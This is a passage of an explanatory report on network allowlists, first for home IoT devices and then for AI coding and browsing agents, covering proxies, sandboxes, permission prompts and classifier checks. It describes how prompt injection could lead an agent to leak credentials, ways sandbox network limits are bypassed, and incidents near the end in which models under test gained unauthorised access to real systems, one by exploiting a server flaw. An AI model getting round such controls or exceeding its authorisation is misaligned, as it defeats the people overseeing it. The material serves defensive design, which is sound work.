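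At the domain level, lists more than two years old from other people's homes did almost as well as recent lists from the device under test. Both kept 128 of the 144 functions working. Collecting data from many households seems to offset much of the effect of its age. This is encouraging for brownfield homes because volunteers could maintain such lists without help from device makers.

Hostname-level lists need far more data. On average, the researchers had to sample more than half of a product's devices to see 95% of its hostnames. Companies spread traffic over many servers, often with numbers or random letters in their names, so a new device regularly contacts a hostname that no volunteer has recorded. The number of devices needed ranged from five for an Ecobee thermostat to 200 for a Sonos speaker.

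### Why media streamers are hard to list

The servers a streaming device contacts depend on what its owner chooses to watch or hear. In the volunteers' data, a Google Chromecast contacted a French television channel and an Amazon Echo contacted a Canadian internet provider. Films and music often come from content delivery networks, large groups of servers that store copies close to viewers and may have unpredictable hostnames.

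He and colleagues tested 11 streaming functions with hostname-level lists from the volunteers' data. Seven failed because the devices needed hostnames that were not in the data, and patterns covered the missing hostnames for only four of those seven. A failure could also break other functions, as when the Sonos speaker couldn't stream music and its volume control stopped working too. They concluded that an allowlist was unlikely ever to work fully for devices that play media from arbitrary sources. Like the Echo, these devices have a clear purpose but need to reach an open-ended set of destinations to serve it.

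### Destinations that devices can do without

An allowlist based on everything a device contacts may include destinations the device doesn't need. Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021), in *Blocking without Breaking*, looked for such destinations in 31 devices. They automated one main function for each device, such as switching a plug on through its app, and checked the result from a screenshot or the traffic. They then blocked one destination at a time and repeated the function at least ten times. If the function worked in at least 80% of attempts, they counted the destination as unnecessary and kept it blocked.

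Sixteen of the 31 devices contacted at least one unnecessary destination, meaning one that the tested functions worked without. Across all the devices, 62 of 119 destinations were unnecessary, including every advertiser and other third party. A TP-Link plug contacted four destinations and needed only one. However, the unnecessary destinations also included a server for a Samsung hub with "fw-update" in its name, so an allowlist of only the necessary destinations could leave the hub without security patches.

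The researchers could have turned their results into an allowlist, which permits only the necessary destinations, or a blocklist, which blocks only the unnecessary ones. They recommended blocklists for homes, where people mainly want their devices to keep working, and allowlists for places such as businesses where security and privacy come first. Their blocklist caused no failures when they ran each device's main function once a day for a week.

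That recommendation makes sense for their aim of stopping working devices from sending out more data than they need to. A blocklist does much less against a hijacked camera, because an attacker can send the footage to a new server that isn't on any blocklist. Containing a compromised device requires an allowlist, despite the greater risk of breaking the device.

Mandalari and colleagues also found that the destinations devices needed stayed the same over six months, whereas He and colleagues saw failures after little more than a week. The difference probably comes from how they tested. Mandalari and colleagues mostly checked one function per device and had already merged changing hostnames into broader groups, while He and colleagues tried an average of six functions per product, including factory resets for many products.

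### Precision and breakage

Narrow allowlist entries leave an attacker fewer places to send data, but they fail when a company renames a server. In the tests with volunteers' data, switching from hostnames to whole domains raised the number of fully working products from 7 to 17.

Broad allowlist entries let in traffic the list was meant to block. Mandalari and colleagues found that domains were too coarse for 12 of their 31 devices, because the same domain covered both necessary and unnecessary destinations. A domain may also belong to a cloud company that rents servers to anyone, including attackers. One such domain, amazonaws.com, was on 13 of the 24 domain-level lists that He and colleagues made.

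When an allowlist is built from volunteers' data, one hijacked camera could add its attacker's server to everyone's list, so it is safer to accept an address only if several devices have contacted it. But this also excludes rare, legitimate addresses. He and colleagues measured how much of an unseen device's traffic a hostname-level list would cover. For 20 of the 24 products, the list covered at least 95% of a typical device's traffic when one sighting was enough to include a hostname. Requiring five sightings reduced that to 12 products.

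Device makers could avoid much of this trade-off. He and colleagues suggest that makers name their rented cloud servers under a domain that only the makers control. A single broad allowlist entry for that domain would then keep working when servers changed, without also covering servers that an attacker could rent. Owners can't make this change, so for devices already in their homes they must still choose between lists that break more devices and lists that let more traffic through.

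## Writing an allowlist for an agent whose destinations change

Operators of AI agents also have to choose between narrow allowlists that interrupt work and broad ones that let an attacker's traffic through. The manufacturer, a recording of traffic or the source code can supply a usable list for many fixed-function devices, such as cameras. These sources are less useful for an agent, because its model chooses destinations while the agent is running.

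### Why the device methods weaken

Unlike a camera's maker, the company that builds a coding agent chose only a few of its product's destinations, such as the server that runs the model. The others depend on the user's project, the task and whatever the agent reads along the way. (The MUD standard excludes general-purpose computers for much the same reason.)

Recorded traffic shows only what past tasks needed. *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents' permissions, mentions earlier work on "sandbox mining", in which a tool observes what a program accesses and writes a policy from that. Researchers have tried it on Android apps and Linux containers, which usually do similar things on every run. A recording of the bug-fixing agent working on a date bug would include the date library's documentation, but not the site the agent needs next week for a bug in image handling.

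An agent's source code, like curl's, doesn't contain the addresses it will contact, so nobody can find them by reading the code beforehand. When the coding agent opens the error log linked in a bug report, for example, the model copies the log's address from the report into a tool call.

### How often an agent needs somewhere new

The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next connection goes to a destination missing from a recording. That chance is about N₁/N, where N is the number of connections recorded and N₁ is the number of destinations that appear in the recording exactly once.

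To see why, we can pick a connection at random from the recording and pretend it came last. Its destination would have been new only if no other connection in the recording went there, which is true of N₁ of the N connections.

The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Camera | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Connections recorded (N) | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Destinations seen once (N₁) | 2 | 120 |
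| Chance that the next connection is to a new destination (N₁/N) | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| Chance of at least one refusal in 30 connections | 0.6% | 84% |

The last row assumes that the allowlist contains exactly the recorded destinations and that connections are independent, so the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − N₁/N)³⁰. Real connections aren't independent, since an agent tends to contact the same site several times in a row. If the agent's 30 connections amounted to eight independent choices, the chance would fall to 39%. The estimate also assumes that future tasks resemble the recorded ones. If the agent moves to a different project, the chance of a refusal could be much higher than 84%.

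A longer recording helps the camera more than the agent. The camera soon runs out of new servers to contact, so N₁ stays small while N grows. Each new bug can lead the agent to sites it visits only once, so N₁ may grow almost as fast as N.

A new destination is also a less useful warning sign for an agent than for a camera. At these rates, about two of every 10,000 connections from the camera would go to new destinations, compared with 600 of every 10,000 from the agent. An administrator could investigate the camera's two, but would have trouble finding an attacker's server among the agent's 600.

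### Starting with no network

The most restrictive approach is to block all network access and open it only when someone asks. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works this way by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that when Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, a setup phase uses internet access to install the software the project needs, and the agent then runs without a connection. Any secrets the user configured are available only during setup, and the system removes them before the agent starts.

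Agents can do many coding tasks without network access. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line benchmark for agents, and found that the official solutions to 53 of them needed no network access. But without it, the bug-fixing agent couldn't open the error log, or download a newer date library if it discovered halfway through that it needed one.

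Defaults matter because many users never set up restrictions themselves. *SideKernel* (2026) reports survey answers from 68 people who used coding agents. Of these, 38.2% were running their agent in a sandbox at the time, and 51.5% had never done so. Most of those without a sandbox had never considered using one. The survey is small, but it suggests that a restriction that is on by default will protect many more people than one they have to turn on.

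### Preset lists

Many coding tasks need access to the same few kinds of sites, mainly registries where programmers download shared code. Vendors have therefore written allowlists that any customer can use.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three starting points for Codex users: an empty list, a preset of 71 domains called "Common dependencies", and unrestricted access. Users can add domains to the preset, though OpenAI warns that finding the right ones may take some trial and error. GitHub's Copilot agent has a recommended list switched on by default. *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of GitHub's reference page, contains more than 200 entries. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a default level, "Trusted", that lets Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's servers reach about 200 domains. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes a similar choice of levels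 for another coding agent.

By comparison, the sample MUD file for a light bulb lists one server. The presets are also broader than their length suggests. Codex's includes google.com and azure.com, and Claude Code's includes every address ending in amazonaws.com or googleapis.com. The amazonaws.com entry has the same weakness here as on the device lists, because attackers can rent servers there. GitHub has narrowed some of its entries. On Google's storage service, for example, it allows only certain folders, such as the one that holds packages for the Dart programming language.

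Companies can add their own entries, such as an internal package registry. Since April 2026, GitHub has let administrators set one list for every project in an organisation and stop projects from adding to it (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*). Anthropic has no equivalent for Claude Code's cloud sessions, where each environment has its own list. An organisation-wide list saves work, but it gives every agent the access that any project needs. If one team's agent needs a mapping service, the payroll team's agent can reach it too.

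### What a fixed list costs a coding agent

Davidovich and colleagues tested a broad preset allowlist on tasks it wasn't written for. They adapted Anthropic's default list into one of 205 domains and added none for the benchmark's tasks. The official solutions used 30 domains, only nine of which were on the list. The list was therefore both too broad, with 196 domains the solutions never used, and too narrow, with 21 they did use missing.

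The missing domains alone made only one task impossible. For every other task, an equivalent file was available from an allowed site. For example, an agent that couldn't reach the usual package archive for R, a statistics language, could get the same packages from another registry on the allowlist.

Davidovich and colleagues then ran 12 models on all the tasks, three times each, under three levels of restriction. On the 82 tasks they had shown were solvable under the strictest level, success fell as follows.

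| Restrictions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 72.5% |
| Agent runs as an ordinary user, not an administrator | 66.9% |
| The same, plus the network list, read-only system folders and tighter limits on privileges | 65.1% |

Most of the loss in success came from removing administrator rights, before any network restriction applied. The network allowlist and two other restrictions together accounted for the remaining 1.8 points, so the allowlist alone probably had little effect.

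The restrictions had a larger effect on how the agents worked. At the strictest level, 500 of the 2,051 runs with complete logs, about one in four, included at least one refused connection. Those runs averaged 10.5 refusals each because the agents kept trying. On two tasks that the researchers ran 100 times with and without the restrictions, the median cost roughly tripled, almost always because the agent built a substitute for something it couldn't get. Nobody had told the agents what was off limits. Giving them the list at the start might have avoided some of this waste, though the experiment didn't test that.

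These results are encouraging for preset lists, but the benchmark favours them because software packages have copies in many places. The error log in a stranger's bug report may exist at only one address, so an agent that works from bug reports would probably fail more tasks than the agents in this test did.

### Learning a list from logs

An operator can also let an agent run without blocking anything, log its destinations and turn the log into a list. *Securing Codex CLI* (2026) describes a Codex setting that supports this by passing all traffic through the proxy and only recording it. If the agent reads a prompt injection during the recording, an attacker's server can get onto the list, as can also happen when recording a device's traffic. The list will also miss many of the sites that later tasks need.

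Blocking from the start and learning from the refusals takes longer than a log-only trial, but it is safer because nothing reaches a new address before a person has considered it. When Copilot's firewall refuses a connection, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed code change that shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. The reviewer can then decide whether the address belongs on the list.

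Allowlists also collect entries that are no longer needed. *Aletheia* tests for these by removing one permission at a time and checking whether the agent can still finish the task, much as Mandalari and colleagues did for IoT devices. The result holds only for the task tested, so an operator would need to test a representative set of tasks before permanently deleting an entry.

### A list for each task

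A person's job usually changes less often than an agent's task. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reset them for every piece of work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can work out an agent's permissions for each task when it assigns the work, because the task reaches the agent as text.

An allowlist is easiest to write when someone has designed the task in advance. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for testing coding agents that gives each test its own list of domains. The author of a test knows which domains it requires, just as a camera's maker knows which servers the camera uses. A user who types a one-line request hasn't worked out which domains the agent will need.

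In *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the allowlist. Before the agent uses any tool, the model drafts rules for network addresses, files and commands from the user's request alone. It has not yet read any outside content, so a prompt injection can't influence the rules. The user can edit the draft before it takes effect, and an organisation's fixed prohibitions override it. During the task, the system allows whatever the rules permit, blocks whatever they forbid and asks the user about the rest.

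The researchers tested how much the rules would disrupt ordinary work, using five models and three sets of tasks. In one condition, the system refused every action that needed approval. In another, it allowed up to three approvals per task, and a task that needed more counted as a failure. The table gives the agents' success rates as a percentage of their rates without the rules.

| Tasks | No approvals | Up to three approvals |
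|---|---|---|
| Coding (300 real GitHub issues) | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Operating-system commands | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Using websites | 78.5% | 91.7% |

The loss was smallest on coding tasks, probably because most of the work happens in local files. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger loss on web tasks to the greater variety of pages. The loss may be larger still on the open web, because the test used a fixed group of websites that its designers host. The results also cover file and command rules, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from the network list.

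A request doesn't always contain enough information to write the allowlist. If a user asks the agent to "fix the bug in this report", the model can infer that the agent needs the code host, but the address of the error log is inside the report, which the agent reads only after the rules are set.

*Trident* (2026) offers a partial way around this. Its example is an agent that pays a bill whose payee appears only inside an email. The operator sets a limit on what any task may do, with a library of templates such as "one payment to a vendor already on file". At the start of a task, a model picks the templates that apply and can make them stricter, for instance by lowering the maximum payment, but it can't loosen them or write new ones. The email then supplies only the payee. Anything else the agent tries to add needs the user's confirmation and must stay within the operator's limit.

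Templates work when an operator can say in advance what a legitimate value looks like. A company has a list of its vendors, but no such list exists for websites where strangers might post error logs. An operator could still write a template that lets the agent fetch one page linked from the report and send nothing except the request for it. Enforcing that template requires controlling what the agent does at an address, so it belongs with rules on tool calls.

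### Access that expires

An approved address often stays on the allowlist long after the task that needed it has ended. In the illustrative recording, permanent approvals would leave the coding agent with access to 120 addresses it had used only once, and an attacker could later take control of any of them.

Approvals can instead expire when the task ends. Superconductor's *Network sandboxing*, from a company that runs coding agents for software teams, describes three choices when an agent hits a blocked domain: keep blocking it, allow it for the whole project, or allow it only for the current ticket (the piece of work in progress). The third keeps the project's list short without requiring anyone to clean it up. Codex similarly withdraws both internet access and secrets after setup.

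Expiry limits how long an attacker can use an approved address. It doesn't help against an injection in the report the agent is working on, since the agent will act on the injection while the approval is still valid.

### Asking the user

Any allowlist written before the task will omit some legitimate destinations, and most systems ask a person about these. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, for example, Claude Code's proxy prompts the user whenever a program in the sandbox tries to reach a new domain.

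This can produce many questions. In the illustrative example, a 30-connection task would connect to a new destination 1.8 times on average, so a developer who ran 20 such tasks a day could face up to 36 questions about addresses alone. The questions are also hard to answer well because the user may see little more than an unfamiliar domain name.

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, compared with only 3% of individual permission requests, so they do object when there is something to think about.

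Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice dangerous requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so the true rate may be higher, but this doesn't explain the decline within a session as easily.

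Users may also overestimate how carefully they read permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read them carefully. One interviewee described clicking through repeated requests without looking closely, and another sometimes turned the requests off.

The most effective remedy so far is to ask less often. In Anthropic's internal use, a sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because Claude could act freely inside it and had to ask only before crossing its boundary. The remaining requests are more likely to matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. The common alternative, an "always allow" button, reduces requests by steadily widening what the agent may do.

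### Letting a model decide

Alternatively, a second model can answer in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode does this for commands, web requests and other actions that could cause harm, and Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026.

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checking model, or classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so an injection in a web page can't reach it directly. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations either, so those can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reasons about whatever was flagged. By default, the classifier treats sending data anywhere other than the project's own code repository as a possible leak unless the user asked for it.

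Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed nine of 52 overeager actions (17%), in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

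Vague requests make that mistake more likely. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for jobs such as cleaning up old code branches. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones. Some of the misses were edits to project files, which skip the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the risky actions it checked. The 5.7% is probably more relevant to network access, because few requests could be read as asking the agent to send private data to a stranger's server.

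Auto mode's classifier did far better than the people in Anthropic's August experiment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having them check every command as well would have raised the total to 943.

A classifier still can't replace an allowlist. An attacker who gets past the classifier once in 20 attempts can keep trying, whereas an address missing from the list stays blocked however often the agent tries to reach it. The two work better together, as in Codex's optional automatic review, where a model reviews only the requests that the sandbox's rules don't allow, including blocked network connections. This limits the classifier's mistakes to those requests.

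### Narrow and open-ended agents

How well an allowlist works depends mostly on the agent's job. An agent that processes invoices might need one mailbox, one accounting system and the service that runs its model. A reporting agent might need a single database. Their operators can write a list of three or four addresses by hand, as they would for a camera, and leave it unchanged for months. The invoices come from outsiders and could contain prompt injections, but no legitimate invoice requires the agent to visit a new website. A request for an unlisted address is therefore a reason for alarm, as it would be from a camera.

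Coding agents fall in between. A preset list covers most of their downloads, and per-task approvals can cover much of the rest.

Agents that research a question or browse on someone's behalf are at the other extreme. *Odysseys* (2026) collected 200 such tasks, such as comparing products across shops or planning a trip, based on the browsing histories of people in the US and UK. Each task starts at a Google search page and continues across several websites, so where the agent goes next depends on the search results. A list written beforehand could include the search engine but not the sites it leads to. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) found that the most common destinations in runs that had gone wrong were GitHub, Bing and Archive.org. All three are easy to list, but a search engine is of little use to an agent that can't open the results.

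An operator can reduce the number of sites such an agent needs to contact. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, so the agent can read results without connecting to the live sites. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted, since a stored page can contain an injection as easily as a live one. The index also doesn't help when the agent needs a page it doesn't hold or has to log in or buy something on a site. For those tasks, the operator has to allow most of the web and protect the data in other ways, first by keeping passwords and private files away from the browsing agent.

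## Forcing an agent's traffic through a checkpoint

An allowlist doesn't restrict a program that can bypass it. Operators therefore give an agent's sandbox no direct route to the internet, so its traffic can leave only through a proxy. The proxy can usually extract more information about that traffic than a router can about a camera's.

### The path of one request

Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs a command in its sandbox to submit its finished fix. The command tries to connect to the site that hosts the project's code.

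An ordinary computer would send that connection out through its network card, so the sandbox has to remove that option. Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime, which Claude Code uses, leaves only a socket (a local channel between programs) that leads to the proxy outside the sandbox. A company can get the same result with a container or virtual machine whose only connection is a channel to the proxy. OpenShell uses a small private network where, according to NVIDIA, programs can reach only the proxy.

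Most programs find the proxy through a setting in their environment, but some ignore it. In its guide to deploying agents securely, Anthropic notes that curl, pip and Git follow the setting, whereas the built-in fetch function of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, ignores it by default. A program that ignores the setting fails to connect if the sandbox has no other route. If the operator has relied on the setting alone, the program connects directly to the internet and bypasses the allowlist. The operator can make these programs work safely by redirecting their traffic to the proxy at the network level.

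The proxy receives the agent's request to connect to the code host. It checks the host's name against the allowlist, and may also look up and check the matching address. It may attach a credential that the agent has never seen. It then forwards the request, refuses it, or holds it until a person or a second model decides. The fix goes through because the code host is on the list. The error log the agent needed earlier was at an unlisted address, so the proxy would have refused that request or held it for a decision.

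The camera needs no configuration because its packets already go to the router, which compares each packet's destination and port with the camera's rules. For the blood pressure monitor that Hamza and colleagues recorded, the rules allow name lookups through the router and connections to one server on one port, and the router drops anything else without replying.

A proxy can include the reason when it blocks a request. OpenShell, for example, returns an error describing the rule that a web request broke by using a forbidden method or path. A well-behaved agent can save time by reading the error and trying an allowed source, but a compromised agent also learns from it what the proxy blocks.

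### What a checkpoint can see

How precise a rule can be depends on how much of each request the checkpoint can read.

| Level | Readable without decrypting? | Example of a rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | Yes | Allow one server's port for encrypted web traffic | Many sites can share an address, and addresses change |
| DNS lookup | Usually | Allow lookups of the code host's name | A program can connect without looking up a name |
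| Hostname | Usually | Allow connections that name the code host | The program supplies the name |
| HTTP method and path | Not if the traffic is encrypted | Allow downloads from one folder on the code host | The proxy has to decrypt the traffic |

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names, such as a code host's, into numeric addresses. A router can read a device's lookups to work out which names the device's later connections belong to. This fails when a device connects to addresses it has never looked up, as the Wyze camera described earlier did. A proxy can avoid the problem by accepting only names and doing the lookups itself.

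The owner of a domain name decides which address it leads to and can change that address at any time. An attacker could point an innocent-looking name at a machine inside the company, a trick called DNS rebinding. Codex therefore refuses names that lead to private addresses, even if they are on the allowlist, and blocks connections when a lookup fails or times out. OpenAI describes the check as best-effort, because the address could still change between the check and the connection. Preventing that completely would require connecting only to the address Codex checked.

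OpenShell makes a similar check but exempts internal machines that the operator has listed by exact name. It always blocks a few special address ranges, including the one cloud providers use for metadata services, which give a rented machine information about itself and often credentials.

When a program requests a connection, a proxy that filters by hostname checks the name the program gives against the allowlist. Once the encrypted connection is open, the proxy can't see whether the requests inside it are meant for the same host. Anthropic's runtime works this way by default, and its guide warns that code in the sandbox could exploit this to reach hosts outside the allowlist. Ordinary programs give the right name, so the check still stops most unwanted connections, but it is weaker against an attacker who has studied it.

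The most detailed rules use the method and path of a web request. The method specifies the action, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it. The path identifies a page, folder or function on the site. Such a rule could let the coding agent read any issue in one project without letting it write anywhere else.

GitHub lets customers write Copilot rules for a domain or for a web address. A domain rule covers everything on the domain and its subdomains, while a web address rule can cover a single folder of a package server. OpenShell can restrict requests by path and method, and has a ready-made "read-only" setting.

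Even the path may not show what a request does. In GraphQL, a common way of querying online services, requests to read and delete data can use the same path and method and differ only in the body. OpenShell can read that body and allow or refuse particular operations. But the proxy needs separate support for each new format, whereas a hostname rule works the same way for every website.

### Why reading the path requires decryption

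Nearly all web traffic now uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the data sent between a program and the site it contacts. When the connection opens, the site presents a certificate to prove that it owns its name. A proxy that only relays the connection can read the hostname and measure how much data moves in each direction, but it can't read the request's method or path, or any of the content.

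To see more, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents the agent's program with a certificate it has made for the code host, reads the request, applies the rules, and sends the request on to the real site over a second encrypted connection. Attackers can intercept traffic in much the same way, so programs reject the substitute certificate. The operator has to install the proxy's certificate authority in the sandbox so that programs there trust the certificates it issues.

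An agent's encrypted traffic is easier to inspect than a camera's because a company can change which certificates its sandbox trusts, while a camera's owner usually can't change which ones the camera trusts. Device researchers have mostly had to rely on what they can see from outside the device. In *BehavIoT*, for example, Hu, Dubois and Choffnes (2023) got hostnames from DNS lookups and from the unencrypted start of TLS connections, and didn't try to decrypt the rest.

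Decryption adds work. OpenShell decrypts traffic by default and creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox. It then has to set six environment variables, because Node.js, curl, Git and other programs look for trusted certificates in different places. Some services also require a certificate from the program that contacts them, which the proxy can't supply. The operator has to turn decryption off for those services, which also disables the path rules for them.

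A decrypting proxy is also an attractive target because it handles private source code, passwords and tokens in readable form, often for many agents at once. A flaw in it can therefore expose more than a compromise of any single sandbox would. Hostname rules may be enough for a coding agent that only downloads public packages. Decryption is easier to justify for a site where the agent can both read and write, because the hostname reveals almost nothing about what the agent is doing there.

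### Credentials the agent never sees

The coding agent needs a credential to show the code host that it has permission to submit its fix. If the credential is in the sandbox, an attacker can use prompt injection to instruct the agent to send it to them. The proxy can hold the credential instead and add it to each request on the way out.

Claude Code's cloud version routes traffic from Git, the program developers use to track and submit changes to code, through Anthropic's Git proxy. Git inside the sandbox has a limited credential that works only with this proxy, so an attacker who steals it can't use it directly with GitHub. The proxy verifies the credential, checks that the agent is submitting to the configured branch of the project, and attaches the real token before sending the request to GitHub.

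OpenShell handles requests to language models in a similar way. According to NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, a program in the sandbox contacts a special local address, and the router behind it removes any credentials the program sent and adds the configured ones. NVIDIA advises against also putting the model provider's normal address on the allowlist. If that address were allowed, the agent could bypass the router and contact the provider directly with a stolen key or one written into a file.

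Even if the proxy hides a credential from a compromised agent, the agent can still do anything the credential permits through the proxy. If the proxy adds a full-access token to every request for the code host, the agent can delete a project as easily as it can submit a fix. The Git proxy's branch check is therefore as important for security as hiding the credential. In general, the proxy should hold a credential with narrow rights and check what each request would do with it.

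An operator can avoid decryption here by moving the whole action outside the sandbox. The agent calls a tool such as "submit this change", and a separate service holding the credential contacts the code host over its own encrypted connection. Anthropic's deployment guide lists this as one of two main approaches for services other than the model, the other being a proxy that decrypts traffic. Someone has to write a tool for each service, but the tool can offer only the actions the agent needs. (Removing secrets before the agent starts, as Codex's cloud version does, works only if the agent can finish without them.)

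### How four products compare

The four products below all limit an agent's connections, but they differ in which programs they cover and in their defaults. The Codex row describes the version that runs on a user's own machine.

| Product | Default | What it covers | What it checks | Unlisted destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox runtime | No network | Commands the agent runs, and programs they start | The hostname the program states | Asks the user |
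| GitHub Copilot's firewall | Recommended allowlist | Programs started through the agent's Bash tool | Domain, or web address with path | Refuses and adds a warning to the proposed change |
| Codex | No network | Commands the agent runs, and programs they start | Hostname and the address it leads to, if the proxy is on | Asks the user or an automatic reviewer |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | No network beyond listed destinations | Everything in the sandbox | Host, port and calling program; method and path if configured | Refuses until an operator approves |

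OpenShell can apply the most detailed rules, but an operator has to write them. If a rule names a destination without specifying a protocol, OpenShell checks only the host, port and program and then relays anything. If the operator adds rules on method and path, OpenShell by default logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to learn what normal traffic looks like, then switching to blocking. That is sensible advice for avoiding breakage, but an operator who never switches gets no protection from the method and path rules.

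Codex has a similar trap because separate settings turn on network access and the filtering proxy. If the network is on and the proxy is off, commands have unrestricted internet access. A user who only wanted to let the agent download a package could easily turn on the network and overlook the proxy.

When an operator approves a destination in OpenShell, it stays approved until someone deletes the sandbox and creates a new one. An agent that keeps the same sandbox for months will accumulate approved destinations, while an agent that gets a new sandbox for each task starts each task with only the destinations on the written allowlist.

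### Traffic that never reaches the checkpoint

Copilot's firewall applies only to programs that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs commands. It does not cover tool servers or the setup steps that a project's owners configure. A compromised agent might therefore be able to reach an unlisted site through a tool server, and a malicious package installed during setup could contact any server. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that customers should not treat it as a complete solution.

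Claude Cowork has a comparable gap, because its virtual machine's network rules do not cover local tool servers, which run outside the virtual machine. Anthropic originally ran these servers inside it but moved them out because they were hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some needed to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as databases. Anthropic now treats a local tool server like any other software the user installs and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

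Commands can also bypass the restrictions of Claude Code's sandbox, because a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether they apply. This lets a user approve exceptions, but Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click could lead that process to run a command unrestricted. In Cowork's first version, the agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. That was stricter, but the product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent out and kept only the execution of its code inside the virtual machine.

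File restrictions matter here too, because an agent that can change system files or the sandbox's own settings may be able to remove the network restriction. OpenShell limits file access through a feature of the Linux kernel. If the kernel lacks that feature, OpenShell by default records a serious warning and starts the sandbox anyway, but operators can configure it not to start the sandbox in that case.

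A camera with its own mobile-data connection bypasses the router in much the same way, but an agent's unprotected routes are often features the operator added deliberately, such as a connection to a company database. Before trusting an allowlist, an operator needs to list every process that acts for the agent and find out how each one reaches the network.

### Testing whether the boundary exists

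In November 2025, Claude Code's sandbox allowed connections to any server if the user's allowlist was empty. According to Anthropic's documentation, an empty list meant no network access, but the code turned on the restrictions only when the list had at least one entry.

The code made a single decision about whether to run a filtering proxy and whether to block the network, when it needed to make two. An empty list makes the proxy unnecessary, because no destination could pass the filter, but the code still has to block the network. Anthropic's fix separated the two decisions, and the corrected version of Claude Code came out on 26 November, five days after a researcher reported the fault. Anyone who set an empty list and tried to open a website from inside the sandbox would have found the fault in seconds, without having to trick the model or find a hole in the operating system.

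The same lesson was repeated in 2026, with much more serious consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had disclosed three of these in July, and the fourth dates from January 2026. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected, so the models didn't need to break out of them.

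Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, knew about the open path until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to notice it. Anthropic attributed the problem to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and concluded that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal it sooner. It also believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

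Other developers had also used Irregular's environments. OpenAI (2026) reported that a misconfiguration in those environments had connected its models to the internet, and Meta confirmed the same for its Muse Spark 1.1 model, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. A developer that relies on a partner's assurance of isolation is therefore exposed to the partner's mistakes. Irregular has since promised better documentation of its test setups and log monitoring that can handle the volume of traffic, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

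Working out afterwards what had happened was far harder than testing beforehand would have been. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of test runs, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the review to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as severe.

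Testing the checkpoint directly takes less effort. The tester works from inside the sandbox and tries to reach an unlisted site by name and by numeric address, look up an outside name, and contact an internal machine. All four attempts should fail. The tester should also confirm that a permitted site still works, since a broken connection would also make the other attempts fail. The tester should repeat the tests from each kind of process, including tool servers, and after every update. Codex includes a command that runs any program under its sandbox, which makes these tests easy. A camera is harder to test because its owner can't tell it to contact a forbidden address and can only watch what the router blocks.

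Such tests can't establish that the checkpoint itself is secure. In the Hugging Face incident, the test environment's only permitted route led through a server that stored copies of software packages, and OpenAI (2026) found that its models had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server. Attempts to open forbidden websites would still have failed as intended. Like any other software exposed to an attacker, the checkpoint needs scrutiny, quick updates and as few functions as possible. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products had been dependable, but that the allowlist proxy it wrote itself had failed.

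### Refused connections as alarms

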